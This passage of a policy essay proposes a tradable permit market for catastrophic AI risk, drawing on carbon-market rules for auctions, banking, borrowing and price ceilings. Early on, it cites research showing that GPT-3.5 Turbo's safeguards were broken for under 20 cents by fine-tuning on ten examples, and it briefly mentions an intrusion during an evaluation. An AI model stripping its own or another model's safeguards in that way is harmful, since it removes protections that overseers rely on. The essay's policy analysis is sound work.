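Deployers, the businesses that build products on a developer's model, know the most about how people use it. But there are many of them, and few can change how a model behaves or inspect its training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, warns that rules on how models are used can burden developers as heavily as rules on the models themselves, because compliance costs put customers off. Requiring permits only from outside deployers would also leave developers' internal use of their own models uncovered.

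The developer should hold permits by default, since it can do the most to lower the risk and is present at every stage. A deployer should need permits only for risk it adds that the developer's estimate doesn't cover, for instance by connecting the model to laboratory equipment or removing its safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents by training it further on ten examples.

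### The case for regulating the company

If the developer must hold the permits, the regulator can estimate the risk of each model or of everything the company does. The Carnegie Endowment argues that single models make a poor target for regulation. Powerful AI systems combine several models with other software, called scaffolding, and their risks increasingly come from the scaffolding and from the computing power used to run them. If an evaluator tested only C's model in January, the risk estimate would not cover scaffolding that C added in July.

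The Hugging Face intrusion supports this argument. OpenAI's staff chose the network and safeguards, and they decided whether to keep the evaluation running after the alert. A company that handles alarms badly makes all its models more dangerous, including those it has yet to train.

A permit account for the whole company would reflect such things. It would also let the regulator count a flaw shared by two of C's models once, without dividing it between them. But an estimate for a whole company can hide which system creates the risk, and managers need to know that to reduce it. The regulator should estimate the company's total risk and publish how much of it comes from each system and from company-wide practices.

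If small companies need no permits, C could also avoid needing one by moving a risky project into a subsidiary with little revenue. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates to prevent this, and a permit market should add up the risk of affiliates in the same way. It should also have a separate rule requiring permits from small companies that do something unusually dangerous, because stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model costs far less than any spending threshold.

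### Splitting a run, and counting a risk twice

Any threshold gives a developer a reason to split its work into pieces that fall below the threshold. If the regulator exempts updates that add less than 5 permits' worth of risk, C could split an update that adds 20 into five that add 4 each and surrender no permits. A developer could also split a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations into four runs of 0.75 × 10^25, each starting where the last one stopped, and claim that none crosses the AI Act's threshold.

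The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out that claim by treating further training by the same developer as part of the same model's life, so the four runs count together. SB 53 likewise adds fine-tuning and other later training to the original total. The EU guidelines are looser when one company modifies another's model. The second company normally becomes responsible as the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The 20-cent modification would fall far below that threshold, and four companies working in turn could each add 30 percent of the original computing, more than doubling the total, without any of them exceeding it.

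The opposite mistake is to charge for the same risk at several stages. When training begins, a regulator might require C to cover all the risk expected for the rest of the year, then require this again when internal use begins and at release. The table applies this rule to C's first year and compares it with charging for each stage once.

| Stage | Risk during the stage (millionths) | Permits if each stage pays for all the risk to come | Permits if each stage pays for its own risk |
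|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Internal use | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| Release, to December | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 46 | 20 |

C would surrender 46 permits for 20 millionths of risk. If every developer were in the same position, 100 permits would cover only about 43 millionths, less than half of what the legislature allowed. The resulting margin of safety would be uneven, because a developer that skipped internal use and released its model straight after training would surrender permits at two stages instead of three. The rule would therefore penalise a cautious, gradual release.

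Carbon regulators have faced this problem where upstream and downstream duties overlap. In California, a natural gas supplier doesn't surrender permits for gas it delivers to a power station that must surrender its own permits. South Korea deliberately charges both power stations and large electricity users, because the government controls electricity prices and users might otherwise pay little of the carbon cost. An AI regulator has no comparable reason to charge twice, since a developer that pays once already bears the cost.

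Cumulative accounting deals with both problems. The regulator keeps one running account for each company, and

permits due = risk imposed so far this year − permits already surrendered.

Before each stage or update, the company must show that it holds enough permits for the risk it is about to add. In C's first year, the company would surrender 4 permits after training, another 6 after internal use and 10 at the end of December. Dividing the work into more stages would not change the total of 20.

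For the five small updates, the regulator would compare the whole system with the version it last assessed. After the second update, the added risk is 8, which exceeds the exemption, so C owes permits for all 8. After the fifth, it owes permits for all 20, assuming for simplicity that the higher risk lasts a full year. Comparing whole versions is safer than adding up separate estimates for each update, because changes such as a new tool and a longer working time might be dangerous only in combination.

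When a model passes from one company to another, its account should pass with it. Anyone who modifies the model would owe permits for the risk they add, however little computing they use, and the original developer would remain responsible for the risk it had already created.

### Hosted models and published weights

Yearly permits suit a hosted model, one that customers use over the internet while it runs on the developer's computers. Suppose C's model carries a catastrophe probability of 40 millionths a year and C withdraws it at the end of June. C owes 20 permits for the first half of the year and can sell the other 20. If the regulator loses confidence in the model, it can order C to switch the model off.

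Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall every copy. The developer might stop buying permits the next year, or go bankrupt, and the risk would continue. So the developer has to obtain permits for the future risk before release, while the regulator can still refuse permission.

The cost depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose a published model adds 10 millionths to the probability of catastrophe in its first year. If defences improve so fast that the risk halves every year, the total over all years is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 millionths, and at $40 million a permit the developer would pay $800 million. If the risk falls by only 10 percent a year, the total is 10/0.1 = 100 millionths and the developer would pay $4 billion. If the risk never falls, no finite number of permits is enough. The regulator would have to guess the rate of decline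 when the model is released, and people might later find ways to make the old weights more dangerous.

At release, the developer should surrender permits for each year in which the model will add risk. In the 10 percent case, that means 10 of this year's permits, 9 of next year's, about 8 of the following year's, and so on. If the developer instead surrendered only this year's permits to cover all those years, a model that adds 10 millionths this year would use up this year's entire ceiling of 100. Next year the regulator would issue another 100 permits while the published model still added 9 millionths, so that year's total risk could reach 109 millionths. If the regulator has not yet issued the later permits, it can charge the developer for them at release and issue that many fewer when the time comes.

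Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. If C's hosted model would carry a catastrophe risk of 100 millionths over all future years once its weights were stolen, C needs 2 permits to cover a 2 percent chance of theft during the year. C should hold them from the first day of training, because the weights can be stolen before the model has any users.

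## Selling permits to a handful of developers

The regulator can give permits to developers, usually in proportion to what each developer did in the past, or it can sell them. In the four-developer example, this choice changed who paid whom but not the price or the cuts. The example assumed that no developer could move the price by itself, which is unrealistic with only four.

### Free permits and the reward for past risk

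The simplest way to give permits away is grandfathering, which Bornstein and Bedi write as A = γ × H, where A is the number of permits a company receives, H is its past emissions, and γ is a fixed fraction. The four developers each imposed 50 millionths before the market opened, so a γ of 0.5 gives each of them 25 permits.

Suppose, though, that A had already spent heavily on safety and imposed only 20 millionths of risk in the baseline year. The regulator then divides 100 permits over 170 millionths of past risk, so γ is about 0.59. A receives 11.8 permits and each rival receives 29.4. At $40 million a permit, each rival's allocation is worth about $706 million more than A's because the rival imposed more risk in the baseline year.

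A developer that expects the market can also take extra risk to get more permits. If C raised its baseline from 50 to 80 while the others stayed at 50, it would receive 34.8 permits instead of 25, a gain of about $390 million a year. No ceiling applies in the baseline year, so C's extra 30 millionths would add to the total risk that year. The regulator could choose a baseline year before anyone expected a market, but the estimates would then describe systems no longer in use, and newer companies would get no permits.

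Benchmarking avoids some of this by setting a company's permit allocation at its current output multiplied by a standard rate, such as the emissions of an efficient steelworks per ton of steel. A developer safer than the benchmark would have permits to spare. But AI has no obvious unit of output comparable to a ton of steel. Counting answers to customers would leave out internal use and encourage developers to run their models more.

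An auction doesn't reward past risk, because every developer starts with no permits and pays for what it uses. Developers will object to the bill, which is $1.6 billion a year for C. California uses a compromise called consignment for some of its utilities. They receive free permits but must offer them for sale at the state's auction, and they collect the proceeds. If AI developers had to do the same, the price would be public and no developer could keep its free permits without first offering them for sale.

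### How an auction reaches $40 million

Carbon regulators commonly use a sealed-bid, uniform-price auction. RGGI, Inc.'s *Auction Notice for CO2 Allowance Auction 73* (2026) sets out the procedure for the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations in eleven eastern American states. Bidders first put up money or a guarantee. They then have three hours to submit any number of bids, each stating a price and a quantity, without seeing anyone else's. The auctioneer ranks the bids from highest to lowest price and accepts them in that order until all the permits are sold. Every winner pays the price of the last bid accepted, even if they bid more.

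In the four-developer example, an honest developer offers for each permit the cost of the cut it would avoid. A's tenth permit is worth $40.5 million to it and its eleventh $39.5 million. C's fortieth is worth $42 million and its forty-first $38 million. Ignoring the rounding to whole permits, these are the quantities the developers want at each price:

| Price ($ million) | A and B, each | C and D, each | Total demand |
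|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 35 | 70 |
| 48 | 2 | 38 | 80 |
| 44 | 6 | 39 | 90 |
| 40 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 36 | 14 | 41 | 110 |

At a price of $40 million, demand equals the 100 permits on sale. If developers can bid only for whole permits, the hundredth-highest bid is $40.5 million and the next is $39.5 million. Under RGGI's rule, the price would be $39.5 million, because the highest losing bid sets the price when the winning bids exactly exhaust the supply.

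The regulator can also set a reserve price, below which it will not sell. RGGI's was $2.69 a ton in 2026. The California Air Resources Board's *Auction Notice* (2026) gives $27.94 for California. E&E News' *Prices sag in California's latest carbon auction* reports that the February 2026 sale cleared at that price, with about 4 percent of the permits for 2029 unsold. California offers unsold current permits again only after two auctions in a row have cleared above the reserve price.

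### How four bidders can hold the price down

RGGI covers 200 to 260 companies and plants, according to IETA (2025), an emissions trading association. California's market covers about 400 facilities, according to ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets. Christoph notes that frontier AI development is concentrated in a handful of firms.

With so few bidders, the auction can fail even if the developers make no secret agreement. Suppose each of the four developers bids $200 million per permit for 25 permits and makes no other bids. Total demand then equals the 100 permits for sale, and under RGGI's rules the price falls to the reserve price. If C bids less than $200 million for a twenty-sixth permit, the bid fails and raises the price of its other 25. If it bids more, every developer pays $200 million per permit. No developer gains by bidding differently, and they can trade permits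 among themselves afterwards. Without a reserve price, the regulator would give away permits worth $4 billion. A reserve price of $30 million would bring in $3 billion if all the permits sold.

Robert Wilson found in 1979 that uniform-price auctions can settle far below the competitive price even with many bidders, according to *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009). *RGGI Market Update July 2026* (Xpansiv, 2026) reports that RGGI permits were trading at about $45 before the June auction, which cleared at $35, and were back near $45 by the end of the month. That gap does not show that anyone manipulated the sale, but a regulator could not assume that four AI developers would bid closer to the true value.

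Montero proposed refunding part of each payment so that large bidders have no reason to understate their demand. Each bidder's net payment equals the extra cost to the other bidders of making deeper cuts without those permits. In the example, C would pay about $1.24 billion for its 40 permits instead of $1.6 billion, and A would pay $367 million for its ten instead of $400 million. The regulator would collect $3.2 billion in all. The rebates seem worth giving to get honest bids, although C's $356 million rebate might be hard to explain to voters.

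### When one developer can move the price

Free allocation gives a large developer a different way to manipulate the market. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, analysed a single firm big enough to move the price, trading with many small firms that take the price as given. The large firm sells too few permits, to keep the price up, if it starts with more than it would use in a competitive market, and buys too few, to keep the price down, if it starts with fewer. Total cost is lowest only when the firm starts with exactly the number it would use in a competitive market, because it then has no reason to trade.

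A large seller stops when

price − (permits sold × fall in price from selling one more) = its own marginal cost.

Suppose A behaves this way while B, C and D take the price as given. A would use ten permits in a competitive market. The regulator divides the rest of the 100 among the others, and the split does not affect the result.

| A's free permits | A's trade | Price ($ million) | Total cost of cuts ($ million) |
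|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buys 7.1 | 38.1 | 2,007 |
| 10 | None | 40.0 | 2,000 |
| 25 | Sells 10.7 | 42.9 | 2,015 |
| 50 | Sells 20 | 60.0 | 2,350 |

If each developer receives 25 permits, A's market power adds less than 1 percent to the total cost. If A receives half of all the permits, it sells only 20, compared with 40 in a competitive market, and B cuts its risk to zero because that is cheaper than paying $60 million for a permit. A regulator could prevent this by giving A exactly ten permits, but only if it knew every developer's costs.

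The sulphur dioxide market is somewhat reassuring. Four companies received 43 percent of its permits between 1995 and 1999, yet two studies that Montero reviews found no sign that they had manipulated the price. He cautions that neither study compared prices with marginal costs, which would be the direct test. A catastrophe permit market with only four developers would also be more concentrated, because those four would hold all the permits.

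### Models that need all their permits or none

A developer that is a few permits short may be unable to make its model slightly less dangerous, whereas a power station can burn slightly less coal. Suppose D's next model needs 40 permits and would earn $2.4 billion before permit costs, so D bids $60 million for each permit. If rivals outbid D for 70 of the 100 permits, D pays $1.8 billion for the remaining 30, which are too few to run the model for the whole year. RGGI fills the last winning bid partially in this way, and it bans bids that depend on winning a particular quantity.

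D could resell its 30 permits, but if others will pay only $40 million each, it would lose $600 million. With ten more permits, it could instead go ahead with a project worth $2.4 billion. That is $1.2 billion more than the resale value of its 30 permits, so whoever holds the last ten could demand up to $120 million for each. A regulator also can't be sure that so few companies will trade at all. Montero cites a water pollution market on Wisconsin's Fox River in the early 1980s, where large savings seemed available but only one trade is on record.

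A package bid is an offer for a whole set of permits or nothing. The regulator chooses the combination of bids with the highest total value, which is easy to calculate for four bidders. But there may be no single price at which demand equals supply. Suppose the regulator is selling 100 permits. D bids $4.2 billion for 60, while A and B each bid $2 billion for 50. D wins because A and B together offer only $4 billion, and 40 permits go unsold. At any price up to $40 million a permit, the bidders want 160 permits. At a price between $40 million and $70 million, only D wants to buy, and it wants 60. The regulator therefore has to calculate a separate payment for each winner, perhaps charging D the $4 billion that A and B offered.

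Hosted models may rarely need package bids. If D's model adds risk at a steady rate of 40 millionths a year, 30 permits cover nine months, so D can delay the release until April. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can't do this, because it must cover all the future risk at once. I would use an ordinary auction for most permits and allow package bids for published models.

### Buying permits to keep a rival out

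A developer may also want permits it doesn't intend to use. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, pointed out that a large firm can manipulate the permit market to raise the costs of its rivals in the product market.

Suppose the regulator offers another 20 permits for sale and a newcomer, E, needs all of them to launch its first model. E would earn $1 billion from the model, so it can bid up to $50 million a permit. C already holds 40 permits. Using ten more would save it $200 million in cuts, and it has no use for the other ten, so using the permits is worth an average of $10 million each to C. But C earns $3 billion a year if E stays out and $1.8 billion if E competes with it. Keeping E out is therefore worth another $1.2 billion to C, which raises its limit to $70 million a permit. C can outbid E even though E would gain five times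 as much from using the permits.

This can happen often, because competition lowers prices, and an established firm may lose more from a newcomer's entry than the newcomer gains. Montero's rebates would not prevent it, since C's honest valuation includes the extra profit it earns if E stays out.

Resale makes exclusion more expensive. If E can buy from anyone, C has to keep the price of every permit above $50 million to exclude it. With the original 100 permits, A and B would sell all of theirs, D would sell a few, and C would have to hold 25 permits idle at a cost of at least $1.25 billion. That is slightly more than the $1.2 billion C gains from excluding E. But A and B might also profit from E's absence and refuse to sell to it, in which case C would have to buy fewer permits.

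Excluding E does not push risk above the ceiling, and idle permits keep it below. But customers pay more, and safety suffers in the longer run if E would have built safer systems. Montero doubts that economists could recognise this behaviour from trading data, because in his numerical example the large firm raised prices without changing how many permits it traded. A regulator should therefore set rules in advance rather than rely on detecting the behaviour afterwards.

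### Limits on buying and holding

RGGI's main protection is a purchase limit that stops any bidder, together with its associated companies, from bidding for more than 25 percent of the permits initially on offer in an auction. Copying that figure would be a mistake in a market with four bidders, because their bids could never total more than the 100 permits on offer and every auction would clear at the reserve price. C and D would also leave each auction 15 permits short of what they need. If A and B then held back permits, even without colluding, the resale price would reach $57 million and the total cost of cuts would rise by $92 million. A limit of 40 percent would let C and D buy what they use in the example. The regulator could also let outsiders bid, as RGGI does, since investors would have a reason to compete for underpriced permits.

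RGGI treats two bidders as associated if one holds more than 20 percent of the other's shares or votes, among other tests. Microsoft, which builds its own AI models, held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation, so by that test the two would have had to share one bidding limit. A shared limit would stop a company from getting around its own limit by bidding through an affiliate, but it might also leave two real competitors with too few permits between them.

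A holding limit restricts how many permits a company may own at any time, including those it buys outside the auction. Under the California Code of Regulations, the state can withdraw permits held above the limit and auction them. A holding limit makes cornering the market much harder, but a tight one also blocks useful trades. If no developer could hold more than 25 permits, developers would end up making the equal cuts of the original example, which cost $3.125 billion instead of $2 billion.

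The regulator could set permits aside for newcomers. If it held back ten of the 100 permits and no newcomer appeared, the price for everyone else would rise to $44 million, and the cost of cuts would rise by $420 million. Established companies would also be tempted to set up subsidiaries that qualify as newcomers. The regulator should therefore charge newcomers the auction price, bar them from reselling, and release any leftover permits to everyone later in the year.

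A use-it-or-lose-it rule takes back permits that a company leaves idle. Airports apply such a rule to landing slots, and in early 2020 some airlines flew nearly empty planes to keep theirs. An AI developer could similarly run a riskier system than it needs in order to keep its permits. The rule would also conflict with any right to save permits for later years. A better rule would require developers to offer idle permits for sale when a newcomer cannot find any, which would prevent hoarding without rewarding anyone for taking risks. A developer might still claim that it was about to use its idle permits, so the regulator would have to decide which plans were genuine.

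### What the revenue could do to the ceiling

Selling 100 permits at $40 million each would raise $4 billion a year. California's carbon market has raised $26.97 billion since 2012, according to ICAP's *Compare ETS*. One auction in May 2026 raised $770 million (von Kaenel, 2026, *California carbon market rises slightly before pivotal CARB vote*). Christoph suggests using the proceeds of compute permits for audits and evaluations in countries that lack the capacity to do their own. Revenue from risk permits could also pay for the second team of assessors that would check the official estimates.

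A government that comes to rely on permit revenue has a reason to care how many permits it sells. If the ceiling were 80 permits, each would sell for $48 million and revenue would be $3.84 billion, so raising the ceiling to 100 would bring in another $160 million. The government would receive that money the same year, and the added 1-in-50,000 chance of catastrophe would almost certainly have no visible effect.

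A tighter ceiling can raise more revenue than a looser one. Going from 100 permits to 120 would lower revenue back to $3.84 billion, while cutting the ceiling to 50 would raise it to $5 billion, because C and D would pay $100 million for each permit. *Money Left On The Table* (2025) argues that California's permits would probably have sold for about $41.76 each if the state had tightened supply as buyers once expected. A treasury short of money would want whichever ceiling raised the most, so the legislature should set the ceiling without regard to revenue and give the assessors a fixed budget that does not depend on sales.

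## Saving and borrowing permits across years

Most carbon markets let companies save unused permits for a later year, which is called banking. A few let them use a later year's permits early, which is called borrowing. Both change when companies use permits, but not the total number. The timing hardly matters for carbon dioxide, because a ton does about the same harm whether a plant releases it this year or next, but it may matter a good deal for a chance of catastrophe.

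### Why companies save permits

Suppose the four developers expect more capable models to raise their uncontrolled risk from 200 permits' worth this year to 250 next year, while the ceiling stays at 100. Without saving, a permit would cost $40 million this year and $60 million next year. A developer that earns 10 percent interest would do better to cut its risk further now and save a permit, since $60 million next year is worth about $54.5 million today. The extra cuts raise this year's price, and the saved permits lower next year's. Saving stops being worthwhile once the developers have saved about 19 permits, because next year's price of $52.4 million is then only 10 percent above this year's $47.6 million, which matches the interest rate. The cuts over the two years then cost about $139 million less in today's money than they would without saving.

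*A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing* (Rubin, 1996) derives the general rule that firms able to move permits freely between years do so until the discounted price is the same in every year. This gives the lowest total cost for a given number of permits, just as trading between firms does within a year.

Companies save permits on a large scale when they are allowed to. Power plants in the sulphur dioxide market knew that the cap would tighten in 2000, and between 1995 and 1999 they used only 26.4 million of their 38.1 million permits. If AI developers saved the same share for five years, they would have about 150 spare permits. Together with the sixth year's own permits, these would allow a catastrophe probability of 250 in a million that year.

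### Why free trading in time can bring harm forward

Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that firms free to save and borrow permits will often pollute too much in early years and too little later. Interest gives firms a reason to delay cuts. At a rate of 10 percent, a cut that costs $40 million next year costs about $36 million in today's money. Suppose that rate holds for ten years, while the four developers' uncontrolled risk stays at 200 millionths a year and the ceiling stays at 100. With free saving and borrowing, they would impose 137 millionths of risk in the first year and 52 in the tenth, though the ten-year total would still be 1,000.

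Kling and Rubin's "modified banking" corrects the rate at which developers exchange permits between years. If permits carry the same interest as money, a developer that borrows one permit must return 1.1 a year later, and one that saves a permit receives 1.1. Developers then gain nothing by postponing a cut, and those in the example would use 100 permits every year.

This correction assumes that future harm should be discounted at 10 percent a year, as money is. Hasegawa and Salant (2015), in *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, note that some economists leave damage out of their models and look for the cheapest way to reach a given cumulative cut. A legislature that cared only about the ten-year total would accept 137 millionths in the first year, since the total is the same and the cuts are cheaper.

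### The European permits that expired

In the trial phase of Europe's carbon market, plants could save permits from one year to the next but not past the end of 2007. Ellerman and Trotignon (2009), in *Cross Border Trading and Borrowing in the EU ETS*, counted 6,523 million permits authorised for the three-year phase and 6,145 million surrendered. The other 378 million, or 5.8 percent, became worthless, including about 70 million that the German regulator had taken back.

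The surplus helped push the price almost to zero. *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* presents statistical evidence that France's and Poland's decisions to ban banking into the second phase also contributed. A spare permit that a plant could have kept until 2008 would have been worth about as much as a 2008 permit. Without that option, plants with spare permits had almost no reason to keep cutting emissions in 2007.

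Expiry kept the trial's surplus from weakening the next phase, whereas the surplus that built up after 2008 carried over. A new risk market should also cancel all unused permits at the end of its trial. The earliest official risk estimates are likely to be the worst, and if they were too low, developers would need fewer permits and could save more of them. If those permits carried over, developers could use them to cover real risk later.

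### A limit on each year or on the total

Suppose the four developers use 80 of their 100 permits in each of four years, save the rest and use 180 in the fifth. They use 500 permits over the five years, the same as if they had used 100 every year, and the exact chance of at least one catastrophe is almost the same (499.904 in a million instead of 499.900). But the official risk in the fifth year is 1.8 in 10,000, above the intended ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

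Whether this is a problem depends on the ceiling's purpose. If the legislature derived the ceiling from a tolerable risk over 50 years, saving permits does not undermine that goal. If it wanted to keep the risk in every year at or below 1 in 10,000, saving defeats that goal even though every developer has complied. The legislature should state in the law which goal it intends.

There is a good case for letting developers postpone risk. In the example, saving permits delays 80 millionths of risk by an average of two and a half years. If the catastrophe is extinction, this delay gives people alive today an expected total of about 1.7 million more years of life. Researchers also get more time to find dangerous flaws. If they find one, the regulator can reduce the value of saved permits before anyone uses them, but it can't undo risks developers have already taken.

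The extra research time is worth less than it seems, though, because a saved permit still allows the same amount of risk. If safety research makes risk cheaper to reduce, developers can use the same permits to run more powerful systems. The official total risk falls only if they leave some permits unused.

The main danger of saving permits is that many risky releases could fall in the same year. Developers would probably want to use their saved permits at the same time, because a new training method or a rival's launch would affect all of them. The regulator would then have to assess almost twice the usual amount of risk with only enough staff for a normal year. It might assess the releases poorly in the year when mistakes would do the most harm.

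Saving can also move permits from familiar systems to unfamiliar ones. Suppose the estimates are right for four years, but the new systems in the fifth are twice as dangerous as estimated. The true five-year risk would be 600 millionths if developers used 100 permits every year, and 680 millionths if they saved as in the example. If instead the early estimates were half the true risk and the fifth year's were right, saving would lower the true total from 900 millionths to 820.

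Assessors should get better with practice, but each generation of models may be less like the ones they practised on, so nobody can know in advance whether assessments will become more or less accurate. A regulator can reasonably let developers save some permits, as long as it limits how much risk they can concentrate in one year.

### Why borrowing is worse

Ellerman and Trotignon say that regulators have rarely allowed borrowing because they presume it encourages companies to put off cuts and even to break the rules. Europe's trial phase allowed it because plants received each year's permits by the end of February but did not have to surrender permits for the previous year's emissions until the end of April, so they could use the new permits to cover those emissions. Ellerman and Trotignon found records that suggest borrowing at 475 plants. Those plants borrowed at least 53 million tons'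 worth over two years, about 13 percent of what all the plants short of permits needed.

Borrowing was very profitable because the permit price had collapsed by the time the debts fell due. British plants spent an estimated €458 million on permits from other countries. They would have spent at least €864 million if they had covered each year's shortfall as it arose.

AI developers that owed permits would also profit from a fall in the price, and they could help cause one by persuading the regulator to lower its estimates or the legislature to loosen the ceiling. Suppose the four developers have borrowed 40 permits between them, which leaves 60 for the next year and raises the cost of that year's cuts from $2 billion to $3.92 billion. They would save $1.92 billion if they persuaded the legislature to forgive the debt. A developer with saved permits has the opposite interest, because a looser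 ceiling would make those permits less valuable.

A borrower can also go bankrupt before repaying its permits. Suppose C borrows 40 permits, runs its systems for the year and then goes bankrupt. To offset the 40 millionths of extra risk, the regulator would have to cut the next year's ceiling from 100 to 60. With C gone, A, B and D would pay $40 million for each permit instead of about $22 million, so they would in effect repay C's debt. If the regulator left the ceiling at 100, the extra risk would never be offset.

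A large enough catastrophe would cancel a developer's permit debt. At the official probabilities this makes little difference, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year barely changes the chance of repayment. It matters more if the developer expects upheaval. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the market will be gone within a year, through a disaster, a change of government or an AI breakthrough that makes its present debts trivial. If the permit price were steady and the interest rate on money were 10 percent, it would agree to return up to 1.375 permits after a year for each one it borrowed. Borrowing would therefore appeal most to the developers that expected the most upheaval, and an ordinary interest rate would not deter them.

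### What carbon markets allow now

Governments now run 41 emissions trading systems, according to ICAP's *Emissions Trading Worldwide* (2026). The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* lists each system's rules on saving and borrowing permits. The selection below adds details for China from ICAP and for Australia from RepuTex's *Safeguard Mechanism emissions and baseline sensitivities* (2026) and the Clean Energy Regulator's *Borrowing adjustment application guideline* (2026).

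| Market | Saving | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | No |
| California | Yes | No |
| South Korea | With limits | No |
| Kazakhstan | Within a phase only | No |
| China | With limits since 2024 | Only in 2021 and 2022 |
| Australia | Credits usable until 2030 | Up to 10 percent of a plant's baseline |
| Japan | No | No |

China limits how many permits each company can save. A steelmaker may keep 100,000 tons' worth plus one and a half times its net permit sales between 2019 and 2024. In a market with four developers, a similar limit would make it harder for C to build up a stock of permits to keep a newcomer out, but it would not stop all four from using their savings in the same year.

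### Limits on saved permits

The table shows how different rules affect developers that use 80 permits a year for four years and then as many as they can in the fifth.

| Rule for saved permits | Most permits usable in year five | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|
| No saving | 100 | 420 |
| Free saving | 180 | 500 |
| Expiry one year after the year of issue | 180 | 500 |
| Saved permits grow by 10 percent a year | 202 | 522 |
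| Saved permits shrink by 10 percent a year | 162 | 482 |
| Saved permits may cover a sixth of what each developer owes | 120 | 440 |

The expiry date in the third row has no effect, because developers can use their oldest permits first. In the second year they surrender the 20 permits left from the first year and 60 new ones, which leaves 40 new ones to save. By the end of the fourth year they have 80 saved permits, all issued that year. The expiry date does limit savings to one year's issue, but that still allows 200 permits' worth of risk in a single year. Developers can't get around a fixed end date for the whole market, as in Europe, by using their oldest permits first, but those with spare permits have little reason to be careful in the last few months.

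Modified banking performs worst here. Paying interest on saved permits discourages developers from taking risks early, but it also creates permits that the legislature never approved, so the five-year risk can exceed 500 millionths. If a regulator uses an interest rate, it should charge borrowers interest but pay savers none. Shrinking saved permits keeps the five-year total below 500 millionths, but it discourages useful delay. If saved permits shrink by 10 percent a year and money earns 10 percent interest, saving is profitable only if a developer expects the permit price to rise by at least 22 percent in a year.

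A yearly limit on the use of saved permits caps the total used in any year. If each developer can cover at most a sixth of what it owes with saved permits, the rest must come from the 100 permits issued that year, so the market can't use more than 120. A legislature that wanted a yearly maximum of 100 could issue 83 permits a year under the same rule. But unused savings would keep piling up, and their owners would press the regulator to relax the limit. An expiry date on saved permits would help by keeping the stock small.

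### Interest and collateral for borrowers

Australia restricts borrowing by large industrial plants. Each plant has a baseline, an amount it may emit before it must surrender credits or take other steps. The Clean Energy Regulator lets a plant raise this year's baseline by up to 10 percent if next year's is cut by the same amount plus interest. Interest was 2 percent for borrowing up to 2024–25 and has been 10 percent since. In the regulator's example, a plant that borrows 20,000 tons has its next baseline cut from 195,000 tons to 173,000.

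The plant must also show that it will probably still be large enough to fall under the scheme the following year. This guards against a borrower shrinking out of the market, but it doesn't test whether the borrower can return the permits. The listed conditions also don't prevent a plant from borrowing again the next year. Under the same rules, C could borrow 4 permits, owe 4.4 a year later and borrow another 4 to cover most of the debt. It could repeat this for years, supplying only the 0.4 permits of interest each time, and never make up the original 4 millionths of risk.

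Requiring collateral would protect the regulator from a borrower's bankruptcy, but cash may not be enough. If C deposited $176 million, the value of 4.4 permits at $40 million each, and the price then rose to $56 million, the deposit would buy only about three permits. Next year's permits are safer collateral. The regulator could sell some of them in advance and let developers surrender them early, much as European plants did with permits they had already received. If C then went bankrupt, it would owe nothing because the regulator would already have the permits.

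Early surrender would still push this year's risk above the ceiling. Surrendering future permits for a published model is different because those permits cover risk in the years for which the regulator issued them. The best argument for borrowing is that a developer may be a few permits short in December. But it can avoid borrowing by keeping a few saved permits for such a case or, if its model runs on its own computers, by switching the model off for the last days of the year.

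## Why a price ceiling can breach the cap unnoticed

Developers can use saved permits in a year when safety costs more than they expected, but in a new market nobody has saved any. The price can then rise very fast, as it did in RECLAIM, a Californian market for nitrogen oxide emissions that restricted saving and borrowing. Many governments therefore limit the price of permits as well as their number. Under a price ceiling, or safety valve, the regulator sells as many extra permits as buyers want at a set price, which can conflict with the cap on risk.

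### Floors, ceilings and reserves

*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed a permit market with both a price floor and a price ceiling, now called a price collar. When demand is weak, the price stays at the floor and companies use fewer permits than the cap allows. When demand is moderate, they use exactly as many as the cap allows and the price settles between the floor and the ceiling. When demand is strong, the price stops at the ceiling and the regulator sells permits beyond the cap. A regulator that auctions permits can enforce the floor with a reserve price, while one that gives them all away would have to buy some back.

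*Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty* (Murray, Newell and Pizer, 2009) suggested limiting the number of extra permits. The regulator would hold a cost containment reserve of perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the yearly cap and auction it shortly before companies must surrender their permits, with the price ceiling as the minimum bid. If companies want more permits than the reserve holds, they bid the price above the ceiling.

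The table shows these rules applied to the four developers, with a floor of $24 million and a ceiling of $50 million. The reserve in the last column holds 20 permits on top of the cap of 100, and the regulator sells them for at least $50 million each. Prices are in millions of dollars and risks are in millionths per year.

| Marginal costs | Cap alone | Price collar | Price floor and reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
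| Half what the regulator expected | Price 20, risk 100 | Price 24, risk 80 | Price 24, risk 80 |
| As expected | Price 40, risk 100 | Price 40, risk 100 | Price 40, risk 100 |
| Double | Price 80, risk 100 | Price 50, risk 137.5 | Price 64, risk 120 |

### How the regulator sells 37.5 permits too many

When every marginal cost doubles, at a price of P million dollars A and B each cut P/2 permits' worth of risk, and C and D each cut P/8, for a total of 1.25P. Meeting the cap requires a cut of 100 permits' worth, which takes a price of $80 million. At the price ceiling of $50 million, the developers cut only 62.5. They need 137.5 permits, so the regulator sells them 37.5 more than the cap allows, for $1.875 billion. The yearly risk is then 1.375 in 10,000.

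Each developer holds a permit for every millionth of its official estimate, so the regulator can truthfully report full compliance, and the published cap is still 100. Anyone who added up the surrendered permits would notice the excess, but no one could infer it from how often catastrophes occur. Even if costs stay high for 50 years, the excess raises the chance of at least one catastrophe only from 0.50 percent to 0.69 percent.

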